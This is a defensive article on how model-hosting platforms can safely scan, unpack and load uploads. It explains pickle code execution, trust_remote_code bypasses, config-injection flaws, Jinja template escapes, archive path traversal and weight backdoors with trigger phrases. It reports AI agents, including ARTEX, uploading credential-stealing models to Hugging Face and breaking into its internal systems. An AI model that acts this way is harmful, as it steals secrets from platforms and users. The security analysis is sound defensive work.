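# How model-hosting platforms should scan, unpack and load uploaded AI models

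## What a hosted model contains and what a platform does with it

A model-hosting platform is a website that stores trained AI models and lets people upload and download them, much as GitHub does for software. Hugging Face runs the largest one, the Hub. On 27 November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) had counted 752,269 in July 2024.

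About 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, according to a summary of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Users still created about two million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, counting datasets and small hosted applications along with models, according to 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). That is roughly 6,600 a day, far too many for people to read through.

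A user who downloads a model receives a repository, which is a folder with a history of its changes. The folder holds several kinds of file for different programs. A file can do harm only when a program opens it, so it helps to know which program opens which file.

### The files in a repository

In a language model packaged for Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading and running models, every uploaded file is a model artifact, whether it holds numbers, text or code.

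The largest files hold the weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. A program keeps these numbers in memory as structured objects during training, and serialization turns those objects into a sequence of bytes that can be stored on disk. Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, produces files made of instructions that can call functions when a program reads them. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, is a data-only format that stores numbers and their descriptions but no instructions. Zhao and colleagues sorted fifteen formats by the software that reads them and by whether they can also describe the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. The table draws on their list, except that the programs for GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, come from *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026).

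| Format of the weights | Software that usually reads it | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle and close relatives (joblib, dill, cloudpickle) | PyTorch, scikit-learn, MLflow | Architecture and weights |
| SavedModel, Checkpoint | TensorFlow | Architecture and weights |
| TFLite | TFLite | Architecture and weights |
| HDF5 | Keras | Architecture and weights |
| GGUF | llama.cpp, LM Studio, Ollama | Architecture and weights |
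| ONNX | ONNX runtimes | Architecture and weights |
| Safetensors | Transformers and other libraries | Weights only |
| MsgPack | Flax | Weights only |
| NPY, NPZ | NumPy | Weights only |

A weights-only file can't be used without a description of the model's structure. For a Transformers model, that description is in the configuration, a short text file that specifies the type of architecture, the number of layers, their width and so on. Transformers reads this file early because it has to build the empty structure before loading the weights. The configuration can also point to Python files in the same repository.

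The tokenizer files, which a tokenizer library reads, hold the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into pieces and giving each piece a number, since the model computes only with numbers. Models meant for conversation also come with a chat template. It combines the turns of a conversation into one long string in the layout used in the model's training, with markers for where each speaker begins. Templates are usually written in a small language called Jinja, which has conditions and loops, so a template is much like a program. A GGUF file stores the template together with the weights, and the software running the model applies it to each prompt, as Düzgün notes.

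Some repositories also contain Python code. A configuration file can only describe existing kinds of layer, so researchers who invent a new kind include the code that defines it. Otherwise every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, searched five platforms for such code and found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 4.65% on ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and 100% on PyTorch Hub, which had only 26 repositories. They searched by tags and file names, so the figures count repositories that contain such code, and some of those models may load without it.

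Transformers runs this code only if the user allows it through the `trust_remote_code` setting. The Python interpreter then runs it with the same rights as any other program the user starts. Repositories also accumulate scripts that nothing calls, so Siddiq and colleagues traced which files the loading process could reach. They kept 67,009 of 128,487 Python files, a little over half.

The last kind of file is the archive, a single file that packs many others together, often compressed. ZIP and TAR are the common types. Extraction writes an archive's members to disk as separate files. Some archives are hard to recognize from their names. The checkpoint files that current versions of PyTorch save by default are ZIP archives with a pickle inside, and NumPy's NPZ files are ZIP archives of arrays. A framework can read the members of such a file directly into memory without extraction, and the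 user may never learn that the file is an archive.

### From upload to the first answer

Two more terms are easy to run together. Loading turns a stored file into objects in a program's memory. Inference runs the loaded model on an input to get an output. In everyday speech "running a model" covers both, but they are separate events, and a good deal happens before either. In order:

1. **Upload.** The platform receives the files and stores them as bytes. At this point no program needs to have interpreted them.
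2. **Processing.** The platform's own machines open some of the files, for reasons described below.
3. **Release and download.** The platform makes the files available, and a user's software copies them to the user's machine, usually into a cache that later sessions reuse.
4. **Extraction.** If an artifact is an archive that needs unpacking, a library writes its members to disk.
5. **Loading.** The library reads the configuration, imports custom Python code if the user has allowed it, builds the empty structure, reads the tokenizer and fills the structure with the weights.
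6. **Inference.** The user types a question. The chat template lays it out, the tokenizer turns it into numbers, the model computes, and the tokenizer turns the resulting numbers back into text.

A program that loads a GGUF model has no separate configuration file to read, and many models need no extraction. But in every case, other programs open most of the repository before the model produces its first answer.

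A case from November 2026 shows that an attack may have little to do with the model itself. The security company JFrog found a newly created Hugging Face account offering what looked like a tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. ThreatRoundup reported in *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) that the model's configuration directed the loader to Python files that stole credentials. If the user had allowed custom code, these files ran before the loader read any weights. The account's second model contained no weights, so it could never have reached step 6, but the attack did not depend on that step.

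### What the platform opens, and whom it can harm

Platforms do more than store and distribute files, because users want to see what a repository contains before downloading many gigabytes of it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a tool for exploring datasets in the browser and a service through which customers' programs can query models without downloading them. The company's public listing, *Models*, shows a task and often a parameter count beside each entry. For common formats, software can get this count by parsing the beginning of the weights file. The Hub also hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, small web applications that users write, many of which load models.

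These jobs differ greatly in how much of a file they process. Showing a parameter count requires only a few fields from the header. Converting weights to another format generally requires reading the entire file, and for some formats, fully loading it. Hosted inference loads the model and then runs it. A processing worker is a machine or container that does any of these jobs for the platform. Steps 4 to 6 of the timeline can happen there before anyone outside the platform has downloaded any of the file.

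The platform is the first party an upload can harm. A worker needs access to storage at the very least, and code that takes over the worker inherits its access. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company confirmed that the attack came through a malicious dataset and revoked the compromised keys, according to Darth Sahara's *ИИ-агент атаковал Hugging Face* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) traces how the agent moved from its entry points to other systems inside the company. Although the attack used a dataset rather than a model, the Hub accepts both from the same accounts and processes both.

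A hostile model can also put other customers at risk, because platforms run many customers' jobs on the same physical machines to avoid the cost of dedicated hardware for each. If the isolation between jobs is weak, the model may reach another customer's private weights, prompts or access tokens, even though that customer never chose the model and has probably never heard of it.

People who download the files are also at risk, because the code runs on a personal computer or company server with the user's own rights. Düzgün's scan found five malicious GGUF repositories with a total of 2,428 downloads, and two contained a Windows trojan. Five is a tiny number compared with three million repositories, but a scan can only count what its rules recognize. Cornelißen found that all five were disabled on Hugging Face by 29 November, but pointed out that anyone who had already downloaded a file still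 had it. One of the files was also still available that day from Ollama's own model library, where its page showed 173 downloads.

### Why an upload stays untrusted

Web developers have faced a version of this problem for decades. When a visitor fills in the name box on a website form, the server receives the text as a string of characters. Nearly everyone types a name, but occasionally someone types a database command, and a server that pastes the text straight into a query will run the command. Developers therefore treat all text from the box as untrusted input. The server checks it against what the box should contain and handles it only as data, never as part of an instruction. Developers apply these rules to every visitor because they can't tell in advance who is honest.

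An uploaded model is a large package of files. This is easy to overlook because a repository looks like a publication, with an author and a reputation, and people are less cautious with publications.

The author's account is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only which credentials someone used, and credentials leak. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers using leaked tokens to act as reputable accounts, and others registering abandoned names that once belonged to respected organizations. Siddiq and colleagues set out a scenario in which an attacker hijacks a trusted maintainer's account and adds harmful code to a legitimate, widely used repository, whose badge and download history don't change. They add that honest authors who know little about security publish dangerous code by accident. Banning an account achieves little when opening a new one is free; the account in the JFrog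 case was back under another name within five hours. An account also doesn't show that a person has looked at the files. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub.

Download counts are also unreliable, because anyone who can run a script can raise them. In May 2026 the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated the name of a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. Its code fetched a program that steals passwords and similar data from Windows machines. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) recorded more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, enough for first place among the Hub's trending models, along with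 a suspicion that someone had inflated these figures. If so, the number of victims may be far smaller. But a user who took the repository's place at the top of the trending list as a recommendation would have been misled. Even a genuine count shows only that many people downloaded the file, and few of them will have inspected it.

The uploader chooses the file's name, including the ending `.safetensors`, so a file with that ending may contain something else. Cornelißen instead recognized the file on Ollama by its digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. It exactly matched the digest of the malicious file in Düzgün's analysis. He made the comparison using Ollama's published record of the model, without downloading or opening the model.

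Reputation is still a reasonable way to choose between two models, and a platform might use it to decide which uploads to inspect more closely. But a good reputation can't exempt a file from inspection. Some ways of inspecting a model file involve opening it with the same software an attacker is targeting, a problem the web form mostly doesn't have. A platform therefore has to work out what can act at each step between upload and the model's first answer, how much of that a scan can detect, and which step must come first.

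## Why loading a model can do harm before the model runs

Loading a data-only format such as safetensors is roughly a matter of copying bytes from disk into memory. With other formats, the loader also has to create objects, and something in the upload has to specify what kinds. Libraries do this in several ways, and in many of them the contents of the upload determine which code the loader runs.

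### A pickle file is a short program

Pickle stores the steps for rebuilding a Python object. Its designers chose this approach because an object can belong to any class, including one that someone will write next year, so no fixed list of data types could cover them all. The unpickler, the part of Python that carries out these steps, works as a small stack machine. Instructions add values to the top of the stack or take them off, and a second store, the memo, keeps results that later instructions may need again.

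Take a file that holds the fraction three quarters. Python's standard library includes a module, `fractions`, with a class `Fraction`, and calling that class with 3 and 4 creates the number. In slightly shortened form, the file contains these instructions:

| Instruction | What the unpickler does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `PROTO` 2 | Notes the version of the format | empty |
| `GLOBAL` fractions Fraction | Imports the module and pushes the class | Fraction |
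| `BININT1` 3 | Pushes the number 3 | Fraction, 3 |
| `BININT1` 4 | Pushes the number 4 | Fraction, 3, 4 |
| `TUPLE2` | Bundles the top two values into one set of arguments | Fraction, (3, 4) |
| `REDUCE` | Takes off the class and the arguments, calls the class, pushes the result | ¾ |
| `BINPUT` 0 | Stores the result in the memo under number 0 | ¾ |
| `STOP` | Hands the top value to the program that opened the file | empty |

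The unpickler calls `Fraction` at `REDUCE`, with two instructions still to go. If the second number in the file is 0 instead of 4, a program that opens the file stops with a division-by-zero error. This happens because `Fraction` runs on arguments from the file while the file is still being read, and copying bytes alone couldn't cause it.

Neither `GLOBAL` nor `REDUCE` is specific to fractions. `GLOBAL` accepts any name that Python can import on that machine, and an ordinary installation includes functions that delete files, open network connections and start other programs. Normally, a program writing a pickle gets the name and arguments from the object's class, through a method called `__reduce__`. Siddiq and colleagues point to this method as the way a pickle comes to run arbitrary code, but the class supplies the name and arguments only when a program writes the file. When the file is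 loaded, the unpickler uses only the bytes in it, which the uploader chose.

This order of events defeats two precautions that a careful programmer might take. The first is checking that the returned object is a `Fraction`, which happens too late because the program receives the object only at `STOP`, after the call. The second is relying on errors. If the file breaks off after `REDUCE`, the unpickler reports an error and the load fails, but the call has already happened. Protection has to come before the call, either from a scanner that lists the instructions without executing them or from a restricted loader that rejects unapproved names at `GLOBAL`.

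### Where `torch.load` reaches the same point

PyTorch, the library behind most current models, reads its checkpoints with a function called `torch.load`. In the default ZIP format, the pickle is a member named `data.pkl`, and the other members hold raw blocks of numbers. The function proceeds like this:

1. It opens the file and recognizes a ZIP archive from the first few bytes.
2. It finds `data.pkl` and reads it into memory. The blocks of numbers stay where they are.
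3. It starts an unpickler on `data.pkl`, with one addition: when an instruction refers to a block of numbers, the unpickler fetches that block from the archive.
4. The unpickler begins to carry out the instructions. In a typical checkpoint the first `REDUCE` creates an empty dictionary.
5. For each tensor, meaning a block of numbers with a shape, the unpickler fetches the numbers and calls a PyTorch function that arranges them.
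6. `torch.load` returns the filled dictionary, and the calling program copies the numbers into the model's layers.

A hostile call can run at the very start of step 4, before PyTorch has read any weights. Transformers may already have built the model's empty structure, but the program does not yet have a working model for anyone to prompt.

Loading a harmless checkpoint with several hundred tensors makes several hundred function calls in step 5, so a platform can't reject every pickle that calls a function without rejecting nearly every PyTorch checkpoint. Since version 2.6, `torch.load` uses a restricted unpickler by default, which accepts only a limited set of names. Older installations, and programs that turn the restriction off, still behave as described above.

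### Keras layers and Python files

Keras, another library for building neural networks, has a Lambda layer that can run any Python function. When saving a model with such a layer, Keras can store the function's compiled bytecode in the model's description. When Keras loads the model, it turns the bytecode back into a function. It then typically passes a placeholder through the layers to connect them and work out the shape of each output. Passing the placeholder through a Lambda layer runs the stored function before the model receives any real input. Current versions of Keras don't rebuild these functions unless the user turns off the `safe_mode` setting.

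With the Transformers library, the code arrives more openly, as readable Python files. Users usually load a model by calling `from_pretrained`, which reads the model's configuration. An entry in the configuration can map the library's general model classes to Python files in the repository. If the user has set `trust_remote_code`, the library downloads and imports these files. Importing a Python file runs it from top to bottom. Most lines in a benign file only define classes for later use, but any other top-level statement runs immediately.

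The uploader's code can run while Transformers is still identifying the type of model. Siddiq and colleagues use the repository of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as their example. This early execution is possible there because even the configuration class comes as a Python file. PyTorch Hub has a similar mechanism with a setting called `trust_repo`.

### How common custom loading code is

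To measure how many models depend on such code, Siddiq and colleagues started with fifteen model hubs. They kept the five that were public, allowed a program to list every repository, and worked with loading libraries that can run custom code. They searched four of these hubs by tags and file names, and counted every repository on the fifth, OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
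|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The third column adds up to 46,097, but that total probably counts some models twice. OpenCSG added a feature for mirroring other sites in 2024. That August, it suddenly jumped to 3,863 new repositories with custom code in one month, which Siddiq and colleagues attribute to bulk copying. Growth on Hugging Face looks more organic, with new repositories of this kind rising from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. About 64% of these repositories are for text generation.

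Under 2% is a small share, and a platform could reasonably treat those repositories as a special case. It is harder to tell from this study whether many of them are dangerous. Siddiq and colleagues ran three programs that look for weak code and a fourth, YARA, that matches files against known malware patterns. Bandit, one of the code checkers, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were `assert` statements, which programmers routinely use to test their own assumptions. YARA flagged 7%, and more than four fifths of those matches came from a signature for a 3D graphics format. These findings are mostly false alarms or matters of style, and neither percentage is a count of malicious models.

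About 65% of the weaknesses that the checker Semgrep identified on Hugging Face concerned unsafe deserialization, which largely means custom code that opens pickles or similar files. A user who approves the Python code may therefore also be approving a pickle, which could come from somewhere else.

Approval is also a weaker safeguard if people don't know what they are approving. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 posts, issues and code changes in which developers discussed these settings. Many users believed that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to read metadata. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of the model. The study doesn't report how common these misunderstandings are among users in general, and people who post questions are presumably more confused than average. None of the five hubs had comprehensive sandboxing for custom code during loading as of October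 2025, so a user who misunderstood the setting had little other protection.

### Configuration values that select code

For about six months, Transformers could run code from outside the library even when users left `trust_remote_code` off, which they would expect to prevent this. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a repository's configuration file could name a second repository, and Transformers would download Python code from there and run it without warning or the user's consent.

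The flaw came from a feature meant to make models run faster. Attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others, has several interchangeable versions written for different chips. In March 2025 Transformers gained the ability to fetch such a version, called a kernel, from the Hub, and an internal setting determined which one. Pluto Security found the flaw, and its *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how an uploader could control that setting. Transformers copied every entry in the configuration file onto its own configuration object, without separating ordinary entries, such as vocabulary size, from internal ones. The kernel loader then imported whatever package the setting specified, without checking for consent and before `from_pretrained` returned.

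Hugging Face's programmers had partly anticipated the danger. The library replaced the public version of the setting when it read a configuration, and removed the internal version when it wrote one. But it did nothing about the internal version when reading, which left the library vulnerable. Version 5.3.0 fixed the vulnerability on 4 March 2026, and the public record followed on 24 May.

The number of people exposed is less clear. NVD lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 through the 5.2 series, and only for machines with an optional package named `kernels`. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security traced the code path, and earlier versions didn't have it. The company counts about 232 million downloads of affected Transformers versions during the period, but only about 1.7 million of `kernels`. It argues that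 the `kernels` requirement concentrated the risk on valuable servers rather than reducing it. The requirement may have done both, but the smaller figure is the better guide to scale, and neither figure counts machines that loaded a hostile model. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, gives a severity of 7.8 out of 10. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads were still of affected versions.

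### When the consent check looks at the wrong files

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It has the same `trust_remote_code` setting, and in 2026 researchers found several ways to bypass it. Custom code in Diffusers is usually a pipeline, a Python class that coordinates the parts of the model.

OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), Hugging Face's advisory on three of these cases, attributes them to the same mistake. The programmers had put the consent check in the function that downloads a model, but the custom code started running in a different function. If a user took the model from one repository and the pipeline from another, the check covered only the first repository's files and missed custom code in the second. If the model was already on the user's disk, the library skipped both the download and the check, whether the custom code came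 from the Hub or from the local copy. Version 0.38.0 moved the check into the function that all custom code has to pass through.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes two more flaws with the same root cause. In one, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-44827 Detail*, the loader turned an option the user had left empty into a file name. If the repository contained a file with that name, the loader treated it as a custom pipeline. The checking function didn't make the same conversion, so it didn't detect the custom code. The loaded pipeline could still work normally, giving the user no reason for suspicion.

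The other flaw was in the timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request, checked it, and fetched the remaining files in another. Unless the user had specified an exact version, each request got the newest version at the time. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds in local tests. An attacker would have little hope of changing the files in that gap for a chosen victim, though the owner of a busy repository might catch some downloads by chance. That difficulty probably explains why OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) lists the flaw at 7.5, while the advisory's three cases score 8.8. Version 0.38.0 fixed both flaws on 30 April 2026, six weeks after Zaban and Shani reported them.

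They also found a similar gap in Transformers after the user has consented. Some loading routes look up the newest version a second time before fetching the Python files, so the code that runs may differ from the code the user read and approved. The library prints a warning about the new files but runs them anyway.

Another case involved LightGlue, a model that matches points between pictures. NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* describes how a hostile repository could run code while Transformers was setting up this model, again because of how the library handled `trust_remote_code`. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* dates the faulty code to version 4.53.0 and the fix to 5.5.0.

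Hugging Face has fixed nearly all of these, and up-to-date software is much safer than it was in January. But turning off `trust_remote_code` protects a machine only if programmers have made every path to custom code check the setting, and the libraries keep gaining new paths. A platform's own workers should keep it off, but they shouldn't rely on it to stop custom code from running.

### Code on disk before consent

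Loading a model can also save its code to disk before the user consents, which is less serious than running it. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent*, a note published on 1 September 2026 by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes one case. Models can come with their own Python code for generating text. When Transformers found a file of such code, it copied the file into a local cache before asking whether the user trusted the repository. If the user declined, the code did not run, but the file stayed on the disk.

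CERT/CC revised the note on 24 September. It now lists versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 as affected and 5.17.0 as fixed, and includes a reply from Hugging Face. The company confirms the behavior and traces it to a change in 4.57.0 that reversed the order of two steps. In the 4.57 series, an ordinary `from_pretrained` call was enough to cause the write. From 5.0.0 on, the write happened only if the user explicitly requested the custom generation code.

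Hugging Face rates the flaw "Low", with a score of 4.3, although the standard scale ends "low" at 3.9 and counts 4.3 as medium. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assigned 7.8, which is still the score in OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026). Hugging Face seems right to object that 7.8 describes an attacker who can run code, whereas CERT/CC itself writes that the consent check correctly blocked execution.

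CERT/CC considers it possible that Transformers will later pick up the leftover file by mistake while loading a model the user does trust. Hugging Face replies that the cache path includes a 40-character fingerprint of the exact version of the source repository, so files from two repositories can't end up in the same place. It has invited the person who reported the flaw to demonstrate otherwise. Unless someone does, this is a minor flaw. Even so, a worker's disk may still hold the uploader's files after a refused load, so the platform should clear the disk before the next job.

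### The ARTEX campaign

The attack in the JFrog case from the previous section used several of these routes. On 24 November 2026, an account published a model named llama-3.2-1b-tuned. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the publisher was ARTEX, an AI agent built for offensive hacking and running here on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. ThreatRoundup, summarizing JFrog's research, adds that nobody has identified the person directing it.

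The repository gave the attacker three ways to run code. The hostile Python files would run for anyone who had set `trust_remote_code`. Two pickle files contained the same code, which would run if a program opened them without restrictions. The chat template contained Jinja code meant to escape the template language and run Python. Current defaults stop the last two. PyTorch's restricted unpickler blocks the pickles, and Transformers renders templates in a sandbox. Servers that render templates with plain Jinja don't have that sandbox.

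Once running, the code collected environment variables, where server software often keeps passwords and keys, from its own process and the container's first process. It also took any access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. It then uploaded the results to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled, so to a network monitor the traffic would look much like ordinary work with models.

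The agent's own machine was the first to run it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, a test run sent out the agent's API key, database password and task list. The agent then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours after the first model, it uploaded another, mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights.

The repository didn't need weights, because a loader imports the Python files before it looks for them. The load presumably then ends in an error, but the code has already run. Leaving out the weights also helped the attacker, because the repository contained no pickle for a scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. The code searched for model folders and database settings that ThreatRoundup interprets as signs that the target was one particular model-serving platform.

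Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found nothing where stolen data would have arrived, so the agent is the campaign's only known victim.

### Why testing the answers comes too late

People often decide whether to release a model by asking it a set of questions and checking the replies for mistakes or harmful content. They have to load the model first, so if an upload contains code that runs on loading, the test triggers the attack on the tester's own machine. Mistral-7b-utterance would not have produced any replies to check.

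Good replies from a model are not evidence that it loaded safely. In Pluto Security's demonstration, the model loaded normally after the foreign code had run, and Zaban and Shani's altered pipeline generated images as usual. An attacker has good reason to include a working model. Code that runs during loading also shares a process with the tests that follow, so it could in principle change their results.

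An output filter, which checks a model's replies and blocks the bad ones, doesn't help either. ARTEX's code sent its data over the network directly from Python, and the model produced no text for the filter to check.

Other attacks do work through the model's replies, and these methods have some value against them. In Mir2k, the larger of the two campaigns that Düzgün found, the uploader hid a Windows trojan at the end of GGUF files, after the last tensor. Loading such a file did not start the trojan. The uploader later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command for unpacking it, and the attack depended on a user running that command. A filter could recognize the command in the reply. A test of the model's answers could also have caught it, but only if it was run after the template changed. Someone can also train a model to misbehave, for instance to write insecure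 code when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. That behavior is stored in the weights, so even a safetensors file can carry it, and only tests of the running model have much chance of finding it.

Chat templates can be used for either kind of attack. Mir2k's template worked by changing what the model wrote. ARTEX's targeted the software that fills in the template. That software runs after the user has typed a prompt but before the model computes anything, so a check on the replies would have missed the attack.

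## What can go wrong when an archive is unpacked

Unpacking an archive can damage a machine even if no code from the upload ever runs. *Slippery Zips and Sticky Tar-Pits*, Seth Larson's white paper on his security work for the Python Software Foundation, describes an archive as a series of instructions to a filesystem. Each entry gives a name, a type, some settings and usually contents, and the extractor creates whatever the entry describes. An entry can also create a link to another file. If an entry repeats an earlier name, the later version normally replaces the earlier one.

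These abilities come from the formats' original uses. Engineers designed TAR for tape backups, and a backup should restore a computer exactly, including links and permissions. Someone unpacking a bundle of data only wants the files placed in one folder. Viktorin (2023), in *Filter for tarfile.extractall*, points out that one tool serves both purposes. A model upload is a bundle of data, but ordinary extractors also support the backup features, and they run with all the rights of the account that starts them.

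Some software unpacks archives as part of loading a model. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* singles out NeMo, Nvidia's framework for speech and language models, which stores models in compressed archives.

### Names that lead outside the target folder

Suppose a worker unpacks an upload into the folder `/work/job-17`. The extractor joins the folder and the member's name, so `config.json` becomes `/work/job-17/config.json`. In a path, two dots stand for the parent folder, so a member named `../job-18/config.json` would end up in another job's folder. A name that starts with a slash or a Windows drive letter can replace the target folder entirely. Both are forms of path traversal, which lets the uploader overwrite any file that the extractor's account has permission to change. If that file is part of a program, the uploader's code runs the next time someone starts the program.

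To prevent this, the extractor has to resolve all the dots in the path and confirm that the final path lies inside the target folder before writing anything. The model runner Ollama once lacked this check. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-45436* (2024), versions before 0.1.47 could extract members of a ZIP archive outside the parent folder. Ollama now checks that the path begins with the target folder's path, and its programmers added tests for this, according to the vulnerability database of the security company Miggo.

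Comparing the beginnings of paths as plain text can fail, because `/work/job-170` also begins with `/work/job-17`. The sample code in a guide by OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, has this weakness. Comparing the paths folder by folder avoids it.

Keras's download helper, `get_file`, can fetch an archive and unpack it. According to Miggo, versions up to 3.7.0 checked each archive member's path against the program's working directory instead of the folder the helper was extracting to. OSV's *CVE-2026-11816* (2026) describes the same mistake in all versions before 3.14.0. Programs in containers often have `/`, the top of the filesystem, as their working directory. Every path lies inside `/`, so the check allowed everything in those programs. The ZIP version of the check also crashed when it found a name it should have blocked, which left the extraction half finished.

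### Links

A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file or folder, and a program that opens the link opens that file or folder instead. A hard link is a second name for an existing file. If a link in an archive points outside the target folder, a later member whose path goes through that link will end up outside the folder too, even though its name looks harmless.

A link can also expose files even if no later member of the archive uses it. If a platform's file viewer opens a link to a password file, the visitor sees the file's contents.

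Checking all the names in advance doesn't reliably prevent this, because where a path leads depends on the links that earlier members created. An advance check would have to track how each member changes the disk, which Viktorin considers too hard to expect of users. The alternative is to check each path immediately before writing to it, when the earlier links already exist.

A platform can refuse archives that contain links, because weights, configuration and tokenizer files don't need them. A few honest uploaders would have to repack their files, but the platform would avoid a large class of errors.

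### Permissions and special files

Archives can also store file permissions, and some extractors apply them. On Unix systems, the setuid permission makes a program run with the rights of the file's owner, whoever starts it. If a worker extracts archives as administrator, it may create a program that gives any local user administrator rights. Stored permissions can also let every account modify a file, which could then change between the scan and the release.

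Platforms can avoid this by ignoring the permissions the archive specifies and creating ordinary, non-executable files. OpenSSF's sample code copies only the contents of each member into a new file. Python's rules for source packages, a common way to distribute Python software, require installers to clear setuid and two related settings.

TAR archives can also contain device files and named pipes. A program that opens a pipe may wait forever for another program to write to it. A platform needs only regular files and folders from an upload, so it can refuse every other type.

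### Python's extraction filters

Python's `tarfile` module used to carry out nearly everything an archive specified. The documentation told programmers never to extract untrusted archives without inspecting them first, but it didn't explain what to look for. The public record of the resulting path traversal flaw, CVE-2007-4559, dates from 2007. Viktorin's 2023 proposal, known as PEP 706, finally addressed it by adding filters in Python 3.12. A filter is a function that Python calls just before it extracts each member, and it can change the member's settings or refuse it. Python's *tarfile* documentation describes three ready-made filters:

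| What the archive contains | `fully_trusted` | `tar` | `data` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name with a leading slash | Keeps the slash | Removes the slash | Removes the slash |
| Path that ends outside the target folder | Allows it | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Link that leads outside the target folder | Allows it | Allows it | Refuses it |
| Device file or pipe | Allows it | Allows it | Refuses it |
| Setuid and similar settings | Keeps them | Clears them | Clears them |
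| Stored owner of the file | Keeps it | Keeps it | Ignores it |

With the `tar` filter, the extractor may create a link that leads outside the destination folder, but it should refuse to write a later member through that link. The link stays on the disk, where another program may follow it, so the `data` filter, which rejects such links, is the right choice for uploads.

If a program doesn't specify a filter, Python 3.12 and 3.13 print a warning and use `fully_trusted`, while Python 3.14 uses `data`. The same line of code can therefore be dangerous on one worker and much safer on another, so programs should name the filter explicitly. Only some older versions have received the filters, through a security update. The documentation shows how to write the call so that extraction fails if the `data` filter is missing, which is what a platform wants.

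PEP 706's extraction filters cover TAR but not ZIP. Python's ZIP module tries to clean up file names automatically, but it has no equivalent setting. The filters also don't limit how much data an archive writes. Viktorin rejected an earlier idea for a class called `SafeTarFile`, partly because the name would have overstated its safety.

### How archives got past the filters

On 3 June 2025 Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module* announced several ways around the filters. Four of them affected `data`:

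| Flaw | What an archive could do despite the filter |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-4517 | Write files outside the target folder |
| CVE-2025-4330 | Create links that led outside, and change some file details |
| CVE-2025-4138 | Create links outside the target folder |
| CVE-2024-12718 | Change details such as the modification time of files outside the folder |

OSV's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025) rates the first at 9.4 out of 10 and attributes it to an overflow in `realpath`, the function that follows all the links in a path to find where it leads. If a path exceeded the operating system's length limit, the function could return the wrong location, so the filter would approve one location and the operating system would write to another.

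Programmers can set `tarfile` to skip members that a filter rejects. Because of the fifth flaw, CVE-2025-4435, the affected versions extracted those members anyway.

Python's notice included a few lines of code to reject links containing two dots, for people who couldn't upgrade at once. The code checked only hard links, and it split each path in a way that could miss the dots. Larson's correction, which followed 25 minutes later, checks every part of every link's path. Platforms should be wary of writing their own version, since even Python's security staff got it wrong at first.

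A year later, on 4 June 2026, Ulbrych (2026), in *tarfile.data_filter path traversal bypass allows writing outside the extraction directory*, announced that links with empty or folder-like names could redirect later members. On 23 June, Ulbrych (2026), in *tarfile extraction filter bypass allows escaping the destination directory*, reported that the fix for CVE-2025-4330 was incomplete. When a hard link referred to a symbolic link, the filter checked the symbolic link at its original location, but Python recreated it higher up in the folder tree. A path such as "two folders up" may stay inside the target folder when followed from the original location but lead outside it from the higher one.

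These flaws all arise because the filter has to predict where the operating system will write, and an attacker can look for any case where the prediction is wrong. A platform should expect more bypasses, but the filters are still well worth using. Without one, an attacker doesn't need to find such a case, and when Python fixes a flaw, every program that uses the filters benefits.

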